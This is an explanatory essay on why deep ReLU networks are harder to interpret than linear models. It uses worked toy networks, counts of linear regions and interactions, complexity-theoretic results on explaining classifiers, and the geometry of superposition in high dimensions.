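# Why deep nonlinear networks are harder to interpret than linear models

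## What a linear model lets you read off, and what a deep network does not

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model turns its inputs into its output. A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, and training sets those numbers so that the outputs come close to known answers in a body of data. Discussions of interpretability usually contrast linear models, a mainstay of statistics, with deep neural networks, which underlie current language models and image classifiers. The common view that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are black boxes is roughly right, but depth alone does not make a network hard to interpret.

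### Coefficients

A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed number, called a coefficient or weight, then sums the results and adds a constant. In the model 3x1 − 2x2, the coefficient of x1 is 3, so one more unit of x1 adds 3 to the output, whether x1 starts at 0 or at 1,000 and whatever value x2 has.

Only linear models have the same slope everywhere, as Räz (2024) points out in *ML interpretability*, a philosophical study of why people can grasp some models. Räz concludes that a linear model's global behavior can be inferred from its local behavior, which is probably the main practical advantage of linearity. Someone who sees what each input does at one point knows what it does at every other point, so a short list of numbers completely describes the function.

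What a person reads off a linear model describes the model, not the world. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model of pneumonia deaths that assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. That is a correct reading of the model, but it would be wrong to send asthmatics home because of it. A linear model can also give weight to an input unrelated to the target, called a suppressor variable, because that input cancels noise in another one. Räz distinguishes understanding *of* a model from understanding *with* a model. The comparison between linear models and networks is mostly about the first.

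### A network small enough to work by hand

A neural network is a chain of simple steps called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes several weighted sums of them, and usually passes each sum through an activation function, a fixed nonlinear function. The standard choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The layers before the last one are hidden layers, and a deep network has many of them. The list a layer produces for one input is the network's representation, or internal state, at that layer. Its dimension is the length of the list. We can plot a list of two numbers as a point in a plane, but a list of a thousand numbers is a point in a thousand-dimensional space, which we can't draw.

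Here is a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of dimension two:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
output = h1 + h2

At least one of h1 and h2 is always zero, and the other is the gap between the inputs, so the output equals |x1 − x2|. The effect of adding one unit to x1 now depends on the values of both inputs.

| Input (x1, x2) | Representation (h1, h2) | Output | Output after adding 1 to x1 | Change |
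|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | (3, 0) | 3 | 4 | +1 |
| (0, 3) | (0, 3) | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| (2.5, 3) | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the last row, at (2.5, 3), increasing x1 by 0.1 lowers the output by 0.1. Increasing x1 by 1 moves it past x2, so the output falls to zero and then rises back to where it started. The slope at a point is therefore a reliable guide only for small steps, and you can't tell from the slope alone how small they have to be.

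The Jacobian is the standard table of slopes. It lists the slope of every output with respect to every input at one point. For 3x1 − 2x2, the Jacobian is (3, −2) at every point, which matches the list of coefficients. For the distance network, it is (1, −1) where x1 is larger and (−1, 1) where x2 is larger, and it does not exist on the line where they are equal. This line divides the plane into two linear regions, which are sets of inputs on which a ReLU network behaves as one fixed linear function.

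It is tempting to repair this by fitting a linear model to the network's outputs and reading the coefficients of the fit. Such a fit always has a definite meaning. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) proves that least squares, the usual fitting method, yields the best linear approximation to the average output even where that average is not linear in the inputs. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, give the formula for its weights:

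β = E[X Xᵀ]⁻¹ E[X μ(X)]

where X is the column of inputs with a 1 placed on top for the constant, Xᵀ is the same list as a row, μ is the function to approximate, and E stands for the average over the inputs.

Suppose μ is the distance network, and x1 and x2 are independent, with the same distribution, symmetric about zero. Because the inputs are independent and have mean zero, the matrix E[X Xᵀ] is diagonal, so the weight of x1 is the average of x1·|x1 − x2| divided by the variance of x1. Flipping the signs of both inputs changes the sign of x1 but leaves |x1 − x2| the same, and the flipped pair is as probable as the original. The positive and negative contributions to the average therefore cancel, and the weight is zero. The same is true of x2. If both inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, the best linear fit is the constant 2/3. A person who reads that fit will conclude that neither input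 matters, even though the two inputs fully determine the output.

The same network has a different linear fit on other inputs. If x1 ranges from 2 to 3 and x2 from 0 to 1, the best fit is x1 − x2, with no error. Buja and colleagues show that, in general, the slopes fitted to a nonlinear function depend on how the inputs are distributed, and that they vary from sample to sample even when the data contain no noise.

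### Depth alone is not the obstacle

Suppose a network has layers but no activation functions. Let the hidden layer compute h1 = x1 − x2 and h2 = x2, and let the output be 3h1 + h2. Substituting gives 3x1 − 3x2 + x2, which is 3x1 − 2x2, the linear model from the start. Scardapane (2024), in *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland*, a textbook on neural networks, writes out the general case. If the first layer computes W1x + b1 and the second multiplies the result by W2 and adds b2, then the two together compute

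(W2W1)x + (W2b1 + b2)

which is one matrix and one constant. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), another textbook, carries out the same collapse. A third layer collapses into the first two, and so does a hundredth.

*When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey of the geometry of ReLU networks, notes that a stack of linear layers collapses into a linear model with constrained rank, because a narrow hidden layer limits which matrices the product can equal. The stack can therefore represent fewer functions than an ordinary linear model with the same inputs and outputs, but it is no harder to interpret once someone has multiplied the matrices.

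Without its ReLUs, the distance network computes (x1 − x2) + (x2 − x1), which is zero for every input, so its nonzero outputs depend entirely on the activation function. The Jacobian of a chain of functions is the product of the functions' Jacobians. For linear layers these are fixed matrices, but a ReLU contributes a factor of 1 where its sum is positive and 0 where its sum is negative. At (3, 0) the factor is 1 for h1 and 0 for h2, and at (0, 3) these are swapped. Which weights affect the output therefore depends on the input, even though the weights themselves don't change.

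People put up with this because nonlinear networks can represent rules that linear models cannot. Scardapane's simplest case is two bank clients who are identical except that one has double the income. A linear model can only add a fixed amount per unit of income to that client's score, so it cannot express a rule like "an income of 1500 is low, except if the client is under 30". Even one hidden layer of activation functions removes this restriction. George Cybenko proved in 1989 that such a network, if the hidden layer is wide enough, can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set of inputs as closely as one likes. His proof was for an S-shaped activation function, and later authors extended the result to ReLUs. This flexibility also makes networks harder to interpret, because we learn almost nothing about which function a model computes from knowing that it is a wide network with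 activation functions, whereas we learn a great deal from knowing that it is linear.

### Curvature, and what interactions add

A model can be nonlinear in each input separately and still be fairly easy to interpret. A generalized additive model replaces each coefficient with a curve, so its output is a constant plus f1(x1) plus f2(x2) and so on. In x1² + |x2|, for example, raising x1 by one unit adds 1 when x1 is 0 and 5 when x1 is 2, whatever the value of x2. No single number describes the effect of x1, but a plot of its curve does. Räz attributes the readability of additive models to the fact that the effect of changing one input does not depend on the values of the others, which lets a person study each curve separately. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) also compares the role of these curves to that of coefficients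 in linear regression.

The distance network has no such curves. If |x1 − x2| were a sum f1(x1) + f2(x2), then moving x1 from 0 to 1 would change the output by the same amount whatever x2 was. But the change is +1 when x2 is 0 and −1 when x2 is 1. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one input depends on the value of another. By the definition in *Selecting Feature Interactions*, a larger group of inputs interacts if the function cannot be split into a sum of pieces that each ignore at least one member of the group. If each input is either 0 or 1, |x1 − x2| is the XOR function, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. Scardapane uses XOR as the standard example of a task that no linear model can solve.

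A ReLU makes a model harder to interpret when it acts on a combination of inputs. ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) is additive, so you can plot each input's effect as a separate curve. ReLU(x1 − x2) combines the inputs before applying the nonlinearity, so the effect of x1 depends on x2. Deep networks repeat this at every layer, each time combining the outputs of the layer before.

To capture interactions, statisticians keep the curves and add a function for each pair of inputs that seems to need one. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) notes that a purely additive model may lose accuracy because it leaves interactions out, and that a heat map can display a function of two inputs. One heat map shows the whole distance function, but heat maps work less well when there are many inputs, because ten inputs make 45 pairs and a thousand make 499,500, before counting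 triples. *BAM* (2026) proposes restricting each pair function to an ellipse, on the grounds that freely shaped pair functions make a model hard to interpret intuitively.

Other designs are meant to reduce how much a person has to inspect. *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* (2026) builds every pair function as a product of two curves. With 20 inputs of one kind and 10 of another, a person inspects 30 curves instead of 200 separate pair functions. The paper justifies this choice by citing the finding that people can track only a few items at once. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) gives an input several curves, each valid in a different region. Any one prediction is then easy to follow, but ten inputs with two curves each can produce up to 1,024 different additive models.

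A model whose inputs interact can still be readable. Räz gives the example of a small decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the inputs that ends in a prediction. The questions interact, often several levels deep, but people follow such trees without much difficulty because each step is simple. Interactions do rule out reading the model one input at a time, as a list of coefficients allows.

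### Simulating a model and understanding its parts

Lipton's paper is the best-known attack on the idea that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. Lipton argues mainly by asking what "interpretable" means, and distinguishes three senses in which a model can be transparent. A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and weights and work through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The third sense is transparency of the training procedure, where linear models have a clear advantage because mathematicians can prove that their training converges to a unique solution and have no comparable guarantee for deep networks.

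Whether a linear model is more simulatable than a network depends on their sizes. The distance network takes two subtractions, two ReLUs and one addition. A linear model with 10,000 inputs takes 10,000 multiplications, which is too many for anyone to hold in mind. Lipton concludes that a linear model with enough inputs could be less transparent than a fairly compact network. Räz accepts this but replies that models of every kind get harder to grasp as the number of inputs grows. With the same number of inputs, the linear model is still easier to simulate, and even with 10,000 inputs, each of its coefficients can be interpreted on its own.

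The part of the objection about engineered inputs seems harder to answer. Decomposability requires that the inputs themselves make sense, and the 2018 version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* argues that linear models often need heavily hand-engineered inputs to perform as well as deep networks, which tend to work on raw or lightly processed data. For example, a linear model can compute the distance function exactly if it receives |x1 − x2| as a third input, with a coefficient of 1 on that input and 0 on the others. Preparing the inputs now includes computing the interaction, so the model no longer has to. One such input is easy to interpret because its meaning is obvious. With thousands of them, it may be impossible to increase one by a unit while the others stay fixed, because many are functions of the same few measurements.

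Lipton adds that coefficients are fragile. The coefficient linking vaccination to flu risk can change sign depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity. Räz replies that this concerns how the model relates to the world, and that the function computed by any one fitted model remains clear. That is correct, but many people read coefficients to learn about the world, such as what affects flu risk.

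Comparing the interpretability of linear models and deep networks requires holding something fixed, such as the inputs or the accuracy. A linear model is easier to read than a deep network when both use the same few meaningful inputs. But a linear model that matches a deep network's accuracy on a hard task may have lost much of what made it readable, and how much has to be measured.

Most deep networks in practical use are not compact, either. Räz places them at the unfavourable end of every scale on which interpretability varies: they have many inputs and many weights, they are strongly nonlinear, and their interactions involve many inputs at once. This makes them hard to explain for three reasons. First, an input's effect can change from one point to the next. Second, there are too many inputs to survey, even where each effect alone would be simple. Third, a large network may store more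 features (properties of the input, such as "this text is a question") than its representation has dimensions, as overlapping directions, an arrangement known as superposition. A single number in the representation then need not stand for any one property, whereas in the distance network h1 is the amount by which x1 exceeds x2, and h2 is the reverse. A plot that reduces the large network's representation to two dimensions also has to discard or distort part of it.

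## Proofs about explaining a network's outputs

Mathematicians have proved two kinds of results about how hard networks are to explain. One kind counts the linear pieces that make up a network. The other classifies questions about a model, such as which small change to an input would reverse a decision, by how much computation they take to answer. A proof applies only when its assumptions hold, and they often don't hold for the networks people train.

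### A patchwork of linear functions

A unit is one weighted sum in a hidden layer together with its ReLU, and it is active on an input if the sum is positive. For a fixed set of active units, the layers combine into a single linear function, just as they do without activation functions. The network therefore applies the same coefficients to all inputs that activate the same units.

Here is a network with two inputs and three units:

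h1 = ReLU(x1)
h2 = ReLU(x2)
h3 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
output = h1 + h2 − 2h3

The units switch on and off along the lines x1 = 0, x2 = 0 and x1 + x2 = 1, which cut the plane into seven regions.

| Active units | Output in that region |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| h1 | x1 |
| h2 | x2 |
| h1, h2 | x1 + x2 |
| h1, h3 | −x1 − 2x2 + 2 |
| h2, h3 | −2x1 − x2 + 2 |
| h1, h2, h3 | −x1 − x2 + 2 |

Three units have eight possible on-off patterns, but h3 cannot be active alone, because two negative numbers cannot add up to more than 1. If each input is 0 or 1, the network computes XOR.

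Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, call the set of inputs that share a pattern an activation region. Neighboring activation regions sometimes have the same linear function, so a network never has more linear regions than activation regions, but for most choices of weights the two counts are close. For one hidden layer of m units and n inputs, with the boundaries placed at random, the number of regions is

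C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n)

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of m. With m = 3 and n = 2 this gives 1 + 3 + 3 = 7.

Adding a second layer can produce more regions than the formula allows for a single layer with the same number of units. Suppose a second layer has one unit, h4 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − 2h3 − 1/2). The sum inside the ReLU is linear within each of the seven regions, so the unit's boundary is straight within a region and bends where it crosses into another. The boundary cuts six of the seven regions in two, missing only the region with no active units, where the sum is −1/2 throughout. The four units therefore make 13 regions, whereas four units in a single hidden layer can make at most 1 + 4 + 6 = 11.

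### The maximum number of regions and the usual number

With more layers the advantage grows quickly. Serra and Ramalingam (2018), in *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks*, credit Guido Montúfar and others with constructing, in 2014, networks whose number of regions is exponential in their depth. A one-input example shows how this can happen. The function

t(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2)

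rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. If we feed its output into a second copy of itself, the result rises and falls twice. Each further copy doubles the number of straight pieces, so ten copies have 1,024 pieces between 0 and 1. They use 20 units, and 20 units in one hidden layer could make no more than 21 pieces.

Someone had to choose those weights carefully. Hanin and Rolnick asked how many regions a network has on average when its weights are random, as they are before training. For a network with N units and n inputs, and a cube in the space of inputs, they prove that

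average number of regions in the cube / volume of the cube ≤ (T·N)ⁿ / n!  if N ≥ n
average number of regions in the cube / volume of the cube ≤ 2^N  if N ≤ n

where T is a constant. Depth does not appear in the bound. The theorem assumes that:

- The network has a single output, and no two connections share a weight.
- The weights have a probability density. So do the constants added inside the units, known as biases, even given all the weights.
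- The slopes of the units are moderate. For every unit, every input and every m ≥ 1, the average of the m-th power of the slope's length is at most C^m for some fixed C.
- The biases are spread out. The joint density of any k of them, given everything else, is at most B^k for some fixed B.

T depends on C and B, and so does the minimum size the cube must exceed. The slope condition excludes networks like the ten-copy one above, whose slope doubles with each copy and reaches 1,024. For such networks, C would have to grow exponentially with depth.

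The conditions hold for wide networks with the usual random starting weights. Hanin and Rolnick say that nothing guarantees the constants stay bounded during training, so they counted the regions in networks during training. They trained one network, with three hidden layers of 32 units each, to memorize random labels for points in the plane. The predicted count for its 96 units is 96²/2 = 4,608 regions. The networks started near that number, and training raised the count by at most a small factor, even though more regions would have helped them memorize. Networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, behaved much the same way.

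This looks like good news for interpretability, but it mostly disappears as the number of inputs grows. Hanin and Rolnick suggest that Nⁿ/n!, without T, approximates the count over the whole space when N is much larger than n. For a network of 96 units:

| Number of inputs | Approximate number of regions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 96 |
| 2 | 4,608 |
| 3 | 147,456 |
| 10 | 2 × 10¹³ |
| 784 (one per pixel of an MNIST image) | at most 2⁹⁶, or 8 × 10²⁸ |

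In the last row there are more inputs than units, so the limit equals the number of on-off patterns and rules out none of them. The measured counts on MNIST were small because Hanin and Rolnick counted along lines and planes through the space of images, and a plane has two dimensions however many pixels the image has. For a larger network, with 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 10,000 units, the exact formula gives more than 10^1,190 regions. So the number of inputs, much more than depth, seems to make a complete list of regions hopeless.

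Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* that even counting the regions, without listing them, is in general intractable for networks with one hidden layer. With two or more hidden layers, even approximating the count is intractable. The hard cases with one hidden layer must involve special arrangements, such as boundaries that coincide, because the formula gives the count directly when boundaries are randomly placed.

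A network with many linear regions isn't necessarily hard to understand, though. A network that approximates x² on an interval with a thousand short line segments has a thousand regions, but it is easy to understand from a plot. The number of regions is the length of one exact description of the network, which gives the linear function on each region separately. When that description is too long to read, a much shorter one may still exist.

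### The arithmetic of interactions

Another exact description is a table that lists the output for every combination of input values. If each of d inputs can take ten values, the table has 10^d rows, which is a million rows for six inputs and 10^1,000 for a thousand. A linear model can be described exactly without the table because d coefficients and a constant determine every row.

A list of interactions is shorter than a list of cases, but still too long for a person to read. A thousand inputs form 499,500 pairs, 166,167,000 triples and about 41 billion groups of four. At one second each, someone working without stopping would need almost six days for the pairs and more than five years for the triples.

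These are counts of possible interactions, and a trained network might use very few of them. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, measured how strongly pairs of inputs interact when different numbers of other inputs are present. For inputs i and j and a set S of other inputs, they compute

Δ(i, j, S) = [v(S and i and j) − v(S and j)] − [v(S and i) − v(S)]

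where v is the network's output when only the listed inputs keep their values and a baseline value, such as the average, replaces the rest. The first bracket is the effect of i with j present, and the second is its effect with j absent. In a linear model the difference is always zero. For the XOR network above at the input (1, 1), with baseline 0 and S empty, it is (0 − 1) − (1 − 0) = −2.

Deng and colleagues average Δ over all sets S of the same size m and call m the order of the interaction, though "order" more often means the number of inputs that interact. They then compare the typical size of these averages across orders. In image classifiers, models of 3D shapes, small networks for tabular data and language models such as BERT, the averages were large when S contained less than about a tenth or more than about nine tenths of the inputs, and much smaller in between. This pattern appeared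 early in training and persisted. The language models they tested are far smaller than current ones.

They explain the dip by the number of possible contexts. There are C(n − 2, m) sets of size m, which is largest when m is about half of n. Assuming that the training signals from different contexts average to zero, they prove that the signal for order m is proportional to

(n − m − 1) / √C(n − 2, m)

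With n = 100, this makes the middle orders hundreds of trillions of times weaker than the lowest, whereas Deng and colleagues observed only a moderate dip. They get a close match by replacing n with a much smaller effective number of dimensions, so the agreement is less impressive than it looks. Part of the dip also has a more mundane explanation. Averaging over more contexts cancels more of the positive and negative values, so a table of random numbers would show a dip too.

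If a network were a sum of functions of one or two inputs each, Δ would not depend on S, and the averages would be the same at every order. The measured averages differ, so these networks use interactions among three or more inputs, and no set of heat maps for pairs of inputs can fully describe them. It is still unclear how many inputs typically interact at once, because an interaction between two inputs contributes equally to every order.

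### Comparing models by how hard it is to answer questions about them

Few people who want an explanation want the complete table. A rejected loan applicant, for example, wants to know what to change. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) define interpretability by how much computation it takes to answer such questions about a model. They work this out for both linear models and networks.

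In their setting every input is 0 or 1 and the output is yes or no. A linear model becomes a linear classifier, which says yes if its weighted sum reaches a threshold. For example, suppose a classifier says yes when 5x1 + 3x2 + 2x3 is at least 6, and the input is (1, 1, 1), so the sum is 10 and the answer is yes. Barceló and colleagues study four questions:

- **Smallest change.** How few inputs must we flip to reverse the output? Flipping x1 brings the sum down to 5, so one is enough.
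- **Checking a sufficient reason.** Does fixing a given set of inputs at their current values guarantee the output, whatever the others are? Fixing x1 and x2 does, since the sum is then at least 8. Fixing x1 alone does not.
- **Smallest sufficient reason.** How small can such a set be? Here the answer is two inputs.
- **Counting.** With some inputs fixed, how many settings of the others give yes? If x1 is 1, three of the four settings do.

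The proofs compare difficulty using complexity classes, which group problems by how the work of solving them grows with their size. A problem is in P if some method solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size. A problem is in NP if a proposed solution is quick to check, and NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. Nobody has found a method for any NP-complete problem that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. A problem is in coNP if a proposed counterexample is quick to check. Σ₂ᵖ contains problems in which even checking a candidate solution may be as hard as a coNP problem, and #P contains problems of counting solutions.

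The definition is then as follows. One class of models is strictly more interpretable than another, with respect to a question, if the question for the first lies in a complexity class K1, the question for the second is hard for a class K2, and K1 is strictly smaller than K2. The results are:

| Question about one input | Linear classifier | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that reverses the output | P | NP-complete |
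| Is this set a sufficient reason? | P | coNP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many settings give yes? | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The problems in the first three rows are easy for linear classifiers because the inputs' contributions add up. To find the smallest change that alters the output, you sort the inputs by how much each one supports the current output and flip them from the top until the output changes. To find the smallest sufficient reason, you sort them the same way and keep inputs from the top until those kept guarantee the output. Sorting fails for a network because the effect of flipping two inputs can differ from the sum of their separate effects. In the XOR network at (0, 0), flipping either input changes the output, but flipping both does not.

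Barceló and colleagues prove the NP-completeness result for networks in the first row by a reduction from vertex cover, a problem about graphs. A network with one hidden layer is enough to show how such a reduction can work. Suppose a building's corridors meet at junctions, and a guard at a junction can watch every corridor that ends there. The input xi is 1 if there is a guard at junction i and 0 otherwise. For each corridor between junctions i and j, the network has a unit ReLU(1 − xi − xj), which is 1 if nobody watches the corridor and 0 otherwise. The network outputs yes if these units add up to zero. Starting with no guards, the smallest change to the input that turns the output to yes is therefore to add the smallest set of guards that can watch every corridor. A fast method for finding the smallest such change in every network would also be a fast method for vertex cover, which is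 NP-complete.

Counting is hard for both kinds of model, as the table shows, but linear classifiers allow two shortcuts. If the weights are small whole numbers, a program can count by tallying how many settings reach each running total. Even with large weights, a fast method can approximate the count to any desired accuracy. Barceló and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, neither shortcut works for networks in general.

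They also show that finding the smallest change is strictly easier for networks with 6 layers than for networks with 36. The table can't separate shallow networks from deep ones, because a few layers are enough to make the questions hard, so this result relies on a finer classification and an unproven assumption about it. It applies only to networks whose weights have few digits, and the gap between 6 and 36 layers is wide, so it gives depth a modest role in making networks harder to explain.

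An explanation that is quick to compute may not be informative. Suppose a linear classifier outputs yes when at least 11 of its 21 inputs are 1, and all 21 are 1. Any 11 inputs form a smallest sufficient reason, so there are 352,716 equally good explanations of the same output. A program can find one immediately, but someone who sees only that one could easily and wrongly conclude that the other ten inputs matter less. Barceló and colleagues do not claim to have found the right notion of interpretability, and they note that the ranking of models depends on the question. Counting is easier for decision trees than for linear classifiers, but finding the smallest sufficient reason is harder.

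### Questions about the whole model

All four questions concern the output for one particular input. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) ask similar questions about a model's behavior on every input, and the linear classifier loses most of its advantage on these. They call a set of input features globally sufficient if fixing those features determines the output, whatever values they are fixed at. They prove that every model whose output isn't constant has exactly one minimal globally sufficient set, which consists of the features that can change the output for at least one input.

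| Question about all inputs | Linear classifier | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| Is this set globally sufficient? | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Smallest globally sufficient set | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is it true that this input never matters? | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Does flipping this input always reverse the output? | P | coNP-complete |

We can't quickly tell which inputs matter to a linear classifier, even though we can read its coefficients. Consider a classifier with inputs of 0 or 1 that outputs yes when 4x1 + 4x2 + x3 is at least 4. The third input never affects the answer, because the first two contribute 0, 4 or 8, and adding 1 to any of these does not move the total across the threshold. In general, an input with a small weight matters only if some of the other weights add up to just short of the threshold. Checking this is a version of the subset-sum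 problem, a standard hard problem about choosing numbers that add up to a target.

Bassan and colleagues take this as evidence that linear models lack global interpretability, which seems too strong a claim about linear models in general. The difficulty comes from the threshold, a nonlinear step applied to the weighted sum. In linear regression, where the output is the sum itself, you can tell whether an input matters by checking whether its coefficient is zero. The result does show that this check can fail for classifiers, where people often treat a nonzero coefficient as proof that an input can change a decision.

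*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to ensembles, in which several models vote on the output. The questions about single inputs that are easy for one linear classifier become intractable for an ensemble of only two, though they stay tractable for small ensembles of decision trees. The difficulty arises because each linear model applies its own threshold before the votes are combined. If the two models' sums were added before applying a threshold, the result would be another linear classifier. Networks have the same structure as the ensemble, since every unit applies a nonlinear step before the next layer combines the results.

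### What worst-case hardness means for trained networks

These hardness results concern the worst case. On standard assumptions, they rule out a method that is fast for every network, but they do not show that any particular trained network is hard to explain. The proofs use networks built to encode other hard problems, such as placing guards in a building, whereas a network trained to recognize digits may have regularities that a solver can exploit. Barceló and colleagues list the focus on worst cases among the limitations of their work. Region counts give a reason to take this gap between worst-case and trained networks seriously, since the networks Hanin and Rolnick measured had far fewer regions than the exponential maximum, at least on planes.

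Hard problems are also often solvable at moderate size. Serra and Ramalingam compared their estimates of region counts for MNIST networks with exact counts from integer programming, a standard technique for hard optimization problems. It helps that some units are stable, meaning that they are always active or always inactive on the inputs of interest. A solver can delete the always-inactive units and treat the always-active ones as linear. But the networks had only 22 hidden units each, and Serra and Ramalingam describe listing the regions as prohibitive in general, so these counts are weak evidence about networks with millions of units.

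A different way around the hardness is to accept an approximate explanation. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) look for a linear function with at most k nonzero weights that equals the model's output at one input. They want it to be relevant, in the sense that other inputs to which the function assigns the same value also get nearly the same output from the model. Finding the most relevant function for a network is hard for a class called NP^PP, which contains all the yes-or-no classes in the tables above. So they minimize something easier, the average squared gap between the linear function and the model on random inputs near the original. They prove that the error they care about is at most

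(1 + e^(−σ))^k

times the error they minimize, where σ controls how closely the random inputs cluster around the original. With k = 5 and σ = 3, each input has about a 5% chance of flipping and the factor is about 1.3. With σ = 0 all inputs are equally likely and the factor is 32. The guarantee is therefore useful close to one input and says little about the model as a whole.

In their experiments, an exact solver found provably best answers to the easier problem within seconds on small and medium data sets. On the largest, it could not prove that its answers were the best, but a faster approximate method still worked. Both methods gave more relevant explanations than LIME, a widely used tool that also fits a linear model near one input. Among these works, this result is the best sign that people can get usable explanations despite worst-case hardness. But it depends on choosing a goal that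 tolerates error, and not every approximate goal is easier. Koriche and colleagues cite proofs that, for networks, it is NP-hard to find a sufficient reason even roughly as small as the smallest one. The same is true of decision trees, which people generally find readable, so this kind of hardness is a poor guide to what a person can follow.

Finding a sufficient reason can become harder when it only has to hold for realistic inputs, such as images of digits but not of static. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) shows this with a decision tree that tells images of 0 from images of 1. If the reason must hold for every possible image, finding one from which no pixel can be dropped takes polynomial time. If it only has to hold for realistic images, the method also needs a way to decide which images are realistic. That may require a neural network, which makes the task NP-hard. People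 usually want explanations restricted to realistic inputs, but guaranteeing that such an explanation is correct can mean reasoning about a neural network more complicated than the model being explained.

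## Proofs about storing many features in few dimensions

The proofs so far treat a network as a function from inputs to outputs, but researchers also try to work out which features a hidden layer encodes. A layer with 4,096 dimensions can represent far more than 4,096 features if their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. Whether researchers can recover the features depends on how much these directions interfere with one another.

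### Random directions are nearly perpendicular

The overlap between two directions measures how closely they agree. It is the sum of the products of matching coordinates in two vectors of length 1, one along each direction. The overlap is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

Suppose one of the two directions is random. We can rotate the axes so that the other vector becomes (1, 0, …, 0), which makes the overlap equal to the first coordinate of the random vector. The squares of the random vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and the coordinates all have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. The overlap is positive as often as negative, and its size is typically about 1/√d. That is 0.71 in two dimensions and 1/64, or about 0.016, in 4,096 dimensions, where it corresponds to an angle of about 89 degrees.

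Large overlaps between random directions are very rare in high dimensions. In their textbook *Mathematics of Data Science*, Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) prove that almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its equator, whichever direction one picks as north. *Accumulated Random Distances in High Dimensions* (2020) explains this by slicing a sphere parallel to the equator. In N dimensions, the slice at height t has area roughly proportional to e^(−Nt²/2), which is negligible unless t is of the order of 1/√N.

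A similar formula gives a count of the available directions. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, consider vectors whose coordinates are all +1/√d or −1/√d, chosen at random. The probability that two of them overlap by more than μ, in either direction, is at most

2e^(−dμ²/2)

In 4,096 dimensions, the chance that two random directions overlap by more than 0.1 is less than three in a billion. Adding up this risk over all pairs shows that about 28,000 directions can coexist with no overlap above 0.1, whereas only 4,096 can be exactly perpendicular. If we allow overlaps of up to 0.2, the same calculation gives 6 × 10¹⁷ directions. Superposition is mathematically possible because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the dimension, a result that *Blessing of dimensionality* (2018) credits Kainen and Kůrková with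 discovering in 1993.

Storing features in overlapping directions causes interference when several features are active at once. Suppose the representation is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. To read one feature, we multiply the representation by that feature's direction, coordinate by coordinate, and add the products. The result is the feature's own strength plus interference. Each other active feature contributes its strength times its overlap with the direction being read.

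Suppose 20 other features are active at strength 1 in 4,096 dimensions, and each adds an error of about 1/64 to the measured strength of a given feature. If the signs of these errors are random, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically √20/64, or about 0.07. If the signs are all the same, the total is 20/64, or about 0.31. An error of 0.07 hardly matters when the feature being measured has strength 1, but an error of 0.31 could make an absent feature look weakly active.

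### Distances between random points become nearly equal

The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their overlap. If they are perpendicular, they are 1.414 apart. An overlap of 1/64, a typical size for random directions in 4,096 dimensions, reduces this only to 1.403, so nearly all such directions are about the same distance from one another.

Distances between random points also become nearly equal as the number of dimensions, d, grows, even when the points differ in length. A squared distance is a sum with one term per coordinate. If the coordinates are independent and have the same distribution, the average of the sum grows in proportion to d, while its spread grows only in proportion to √d. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, proved a more general version: if the distance divided by its average has a variance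 that tends to zero as d grows, then the ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest tends to 1. In their simulation of a million uniformly random points, the farthest point was on the order of ten million times as far away as the nearest in one dimension, but only four times as far in 20 dimensions.

This is a problem for anyone who tries to interpret a representation by asking what its nearest neighbors have in common. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) describes the same problem in search systems that fetch the stored items nearest to a query. When all the distances are similar, a little noise can change which items come first.

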